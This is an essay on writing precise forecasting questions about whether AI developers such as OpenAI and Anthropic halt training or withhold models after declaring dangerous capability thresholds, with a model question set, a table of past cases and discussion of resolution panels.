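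The triggering event should be an act that outsiders can observe, such as an announcement. OpenAI made two announcements about Astra, the "cannot rule out" statement of 7 August and the formal determination 25 days later, so a question should specify which one starts the time period.

The writer must then say what has to stop and for how long. "Training that changes the model's weights" is much clearer than "development", which could include evaluations, safety research and the use of a model to write code. The criteria should also cover scheduled runs, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run had begun when the company put it on hold. They should exclude automatic interruptions by monitoring tools, which would be one of the "trivial pathways" that Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists among common faults.

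The minimum length of a hold also affects how easily the question resolves. OpenAI reported on 18 August that its largest planned run was on hold and restarted it on 28 August, so the public record establishes a hold of at least 10 days. A seven-day minimum would have been easy to apply, but a 14-day minimum would have caused a dispute because OpenAI did not publish the date when the hold began.

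Three levels of access to the model are enough for most purposes: the developer's own people, selected outside users, and the general public. Contractors count as the developer's own people only while they work on its projects. Otherwise a company like the fictional Kestrel could give customers access through contractors and still report that it had released nothing.

Successor models are harder to handle, because outsiders often don't know whether a new model came from the withheld one. A practical solution is to count any later model that the developer rates at or above the same threshold, so that the developer can't avoid the question by renaming a model. Counting a repaired successor doesn't imply that releasing it was wrong, since the question is only about who has access.

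A forecasting question is best written without "because of", since OpenAI gave two causes for its summer slowdown and a resolver could not have isolated the effect of either. The writer can instead ask whether the stop was in force after the declaration, or whether the developer cited safety among its reasons. Both are easy to check, though neither establishes the cause.

Finally, the question needs a ranked list of sources, a default answer and a way to settle disputes. The sources should include regulatory filings, because Anthropic announced its November determination in one. The question should also allow for late disclosure, since OpenAI reported its two-week pause after it was over. The default should be the lowest grade of response, so that the question still resolves if the developer says nothing.

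### A model question set

The following set is about OpenAI in 2027. It covers two Critical thresholds that OpenAI had not said any model had reached by early December 2026. These definitions apply to every question in the set:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Rule | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, dated 15 April 2025, whatever OpenAI publishes later |
| Listed thresholds | Critical for biological and chemical capability; Critical for AI self-improvement |
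| Window | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2027, UTC |
| Declaration | A public statement by OpenAI that a model, or its models together, have reached a listed threshold, that it cannot rule this out, or that it is treating a model as though it had. An undisputed published score beyond a numerical limit in the rule also counts. A statement that OpenAI has ruled the threshold out does not |
| Day 0 | The date of the first declaration in the window |
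| The model | The model named in the declaration, and any later model that OpenAI describes as a version of it or rates at the same threshold or above. If OpenAI names no model, the first one it finishes that is more capable than those already on general release |
| Stop | OpenAI halts or puts on hold training that would change the model's weights, for at least seven consecutive days starting on or after day 0. Days when an earlier hold continues past day 0 count. Automatic interruptions do not |
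| General release | Anyone can use the model by signing up or paying, or can download it |
| Sources | OpenAI's website, system cards and regulatory filings; then named OpenAI staff quoted by Reuters or the Associated Press. For questions 2 and 3, evidence published by day 120 counts |
| Default | The last answer listed for the question |
| Disputes | A majority of three judges, named before the question opens, none of whom works for an AI developer or has forecast on the question |

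The five questions are as follows:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the strongest declaration OpenAI will make in the window? | Reached; not ruled out or treated as reached; none |
| 2. If there is a declaration, what training of the model will OpenAI report having stopped between day 0 and day 60? | All; some; none |
| 3. If there is a declaration, who will have access to the model on day 60? | Only OpenAI's own people and its evaluators; selected outside users; the general public |
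| 4. What will OpenAI do to the listed thresholds or their required responses in the window? | Change them in a new version; publish a statement of what they mean or which models they cover, without a new version; neither |
| 5. Will OpenAI announce in the window that it has stopped training, suspended internal use of a model or held a model back from general release, citing safety or security among its reasons? | Yes; no |

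Questions 2 and 3 are conditional, so the platform annuls both if OpenAI makes no declaration. The other three remain open either way. The latest possible day 0 is 31 December 2027, so every question can resolve by 1 May 2028.

Question 3 needs a slightly different default. If OpenAI made a declaration about an internal model and then said nothing about access, the current default would treat the model as generally released. The default should instead be that only OpenAI's own people and its evaluators have access, since a general release is hard to miss.

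### The set applied to the cases

The same questions work for other developers if the writer substitutes the rule and thresholds in force at the time. The table gives the answers as of early December 2026. For question 4, it covers the 180 days before and the 180 days after day 0, or the main event if there was no declaration.

| Case | 1. Declaration | 2. Training stopped | 3. Access on day 60 | 4. Rule | 5. Held back |
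|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not ruled out | None | General public | Changed | No |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Reached, by score | None | General public | Reinterpreted | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated as reached | None | General public | Reinterpreted | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None; ruled out | Annulled | Annulled | Changed | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | None | Annulled | Annulled | Unclear | No |
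| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None for automated research | Annulled | Annulled | Changed | Yes |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model, July 2026 | None | Annulled | Annulled | Unchanged so far | Yes |
| OpenAI's two-week pause, summer 2026 | None for the model behind the attack | Annulled | Annulled | Unchanged so far | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Not ruled out, then reached | Some | General public | Unchanged so far | Yes |
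| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None | Annulled | Annulled | Unchanged so far | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Reached | None so far | General public so far | Unchanged so far | No |
| Anthropic's automated-research threshold, November 2026 | Reached | None so far | Not general so far | Changed | Yes |

Simpler wording would have failed in several of these cases. If question 1 had covered only formal determinations, it would have missed Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The clause about scores covers xAI, which argued that its limit on dishonesty did not apply to a coding model. Anthropic ruled out the threshold for Opus 4.6 after describing a "gray zone" that could be read as a failure to rule it out, so the definition has to give the decision priority over the doubts that came with it.

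Training and access need separate questions. OpenAI's response to Astra would have belonged in two places on a single scale from "full stop" to "ordinary release", because OpenAI stopped some training but released the model on day 27. GPT-6.2 Astra raises a different problem, because once one model reaches a threshold, its successors usually reach it too. A question about whether OpenAI will declare another model Critical for cybersecurity would therefore almost certainly resolve Yes. The model set avoids this by listing only thresholds that no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

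Any question that required a named model would have failed on Anthropic's November determination, because Anthropic based that determination on its overall progress and on models it expected to build. Question 3 has a clause for unnamed models, so it concerns Anthropic's next more capable model. Day 60 is 9 January 2027, two days before the end of the six-week release delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. If Anthropic keeps to that schedule, the model will not be on general release on day 60.

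Question 4 has to start before day 0, because a question about changes after a declaration would have missed two that Anthropic made. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Opus 4, and it made the automated-research threshold harder to meet 125 days before it declared that it had reached it. The reinterpretation option covers OpenAI's explanation of its wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which changed the rule's practical effect without a new version.

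Question 5 is necessary because developers held back models or stopped work in four of the six cases without a declaration. The first four questions alone would have recorded nothing about what the developer did in those cases except whether it changed the rule. The questions still mostly don't cover the Gemini case, because the dispute was about whether Google had to run new evaluations. That case would need a separate question about whether Google publishes an evaluation for each model it releases.

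### Precision and relevance

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. He observed that policymakers care about matters such as the stability of the Eurozone, which are too vague for a tournament. Questions that resolve cleanly tend to be about small things. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) discusses the related problem that a question's wording can direct forecasters' effort away from what the asker wants to know.

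The model set has this weakness. A company that stopped a run for eight days to repair its data, and announced that it also used the time for safety checks, would get credit for stopping some training. Another company might spend months building excellent containment before its model reaches the threshold, then continue without interruption. The answer for that company would be "none", although it may have served the trigger's purpose better.

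The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. If both models had been at a listed threshold, the answer to question 3 would have been "selected outside users" on day 60 and "the general public" on day 65.

Tetlock's remedy was to ask a cluster of small questions, each of which adds some evidence about the large one. A small question is more useful the more the competing views differ on its likely answer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer takes its triggers seriously. They expect 60% of serious developers to stop some training, but only 20% of unserious ones. If the developer does stop some training, the probability that it is serious rises to 75%. Now suppose they expect 70% of serious developers and 90% of unserious ones to make a general release by day 60. A release would lower the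 probability only from 50% to 44%, so that question is much less useful.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters, and produced 75 questions about AI risk whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. They then estimated how informative each question was about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Someone writing questions about pauses could ask OpenAI's critics and defenders what result would change their minds, and drop the questions that neither group cares about.

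The exit condition, which the five questions don't cover, is a good candidate for another question. A forecaster could ask whether OpenAI will have published, by day 60, a document that it describes as its standard for Critical safeguards. For Astra, the answer would have been no. The answer would give the company's critics and defenders a fact directly relevant to their disagreement, though it would not settle whether OpenAI had complied.

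A developer can do well on every indicator in a cluster and still do badly on what the indicators are meant to measure. A panel can judge that directly. Tetlock described a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to have forecasters predict what a panel of experts would conclude, for example about whether Russia had become more aggressive. Forecasters could similarly predict whether three named judges will find, on day 120, that OpenAI's response substantially reduced the danger described alongside the threshold.

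Because judges have discretion, forecasters must predict the judges' rulings as well as the developer's actions. In the discussion of *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, one participant quoted a distinction between writing detailed rules in advance and stating principles with a procedure for applying them later. Detailed rules make a forecast's meaning clearer, but a procedure works better for unexpected events, such as a company reaching a threshold without naming a model.

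Detailed rules can also give an answer that most readers think is wrong. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant cited a Kalshi market in which many traders lost real money as an example of how hard it is to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline. They added that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve on a technicality against the fairly clear answer.

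For factual disputes, a panel can reduce errors. Suppose three judges each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The probability that at least two are wrong, and therefore the majority, is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The forecast for an event with a true probability of 5% would then be about 7.5%, compared with 14% for a single judge. In practice the judges would read the same company announcements, so their errors would not be independent and the improvement would be smaller.

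Metaculus allows such panels, called Resolution Councils, but reserves them for questions that could rank in the platform's top 1% by impact. The writer should keep the panel's verdict on the purpose of a halt as a separate question from the five factual ones. If judges could overrule the factual answers whenever they thought a developer had behaved well, forecasters would no longer know what they were predicting. Each judge should also publish reasons, because a 2–1 verdict on a case like Astra could reflect disagreement about how well OpenAI contained the model or what the halt was for.
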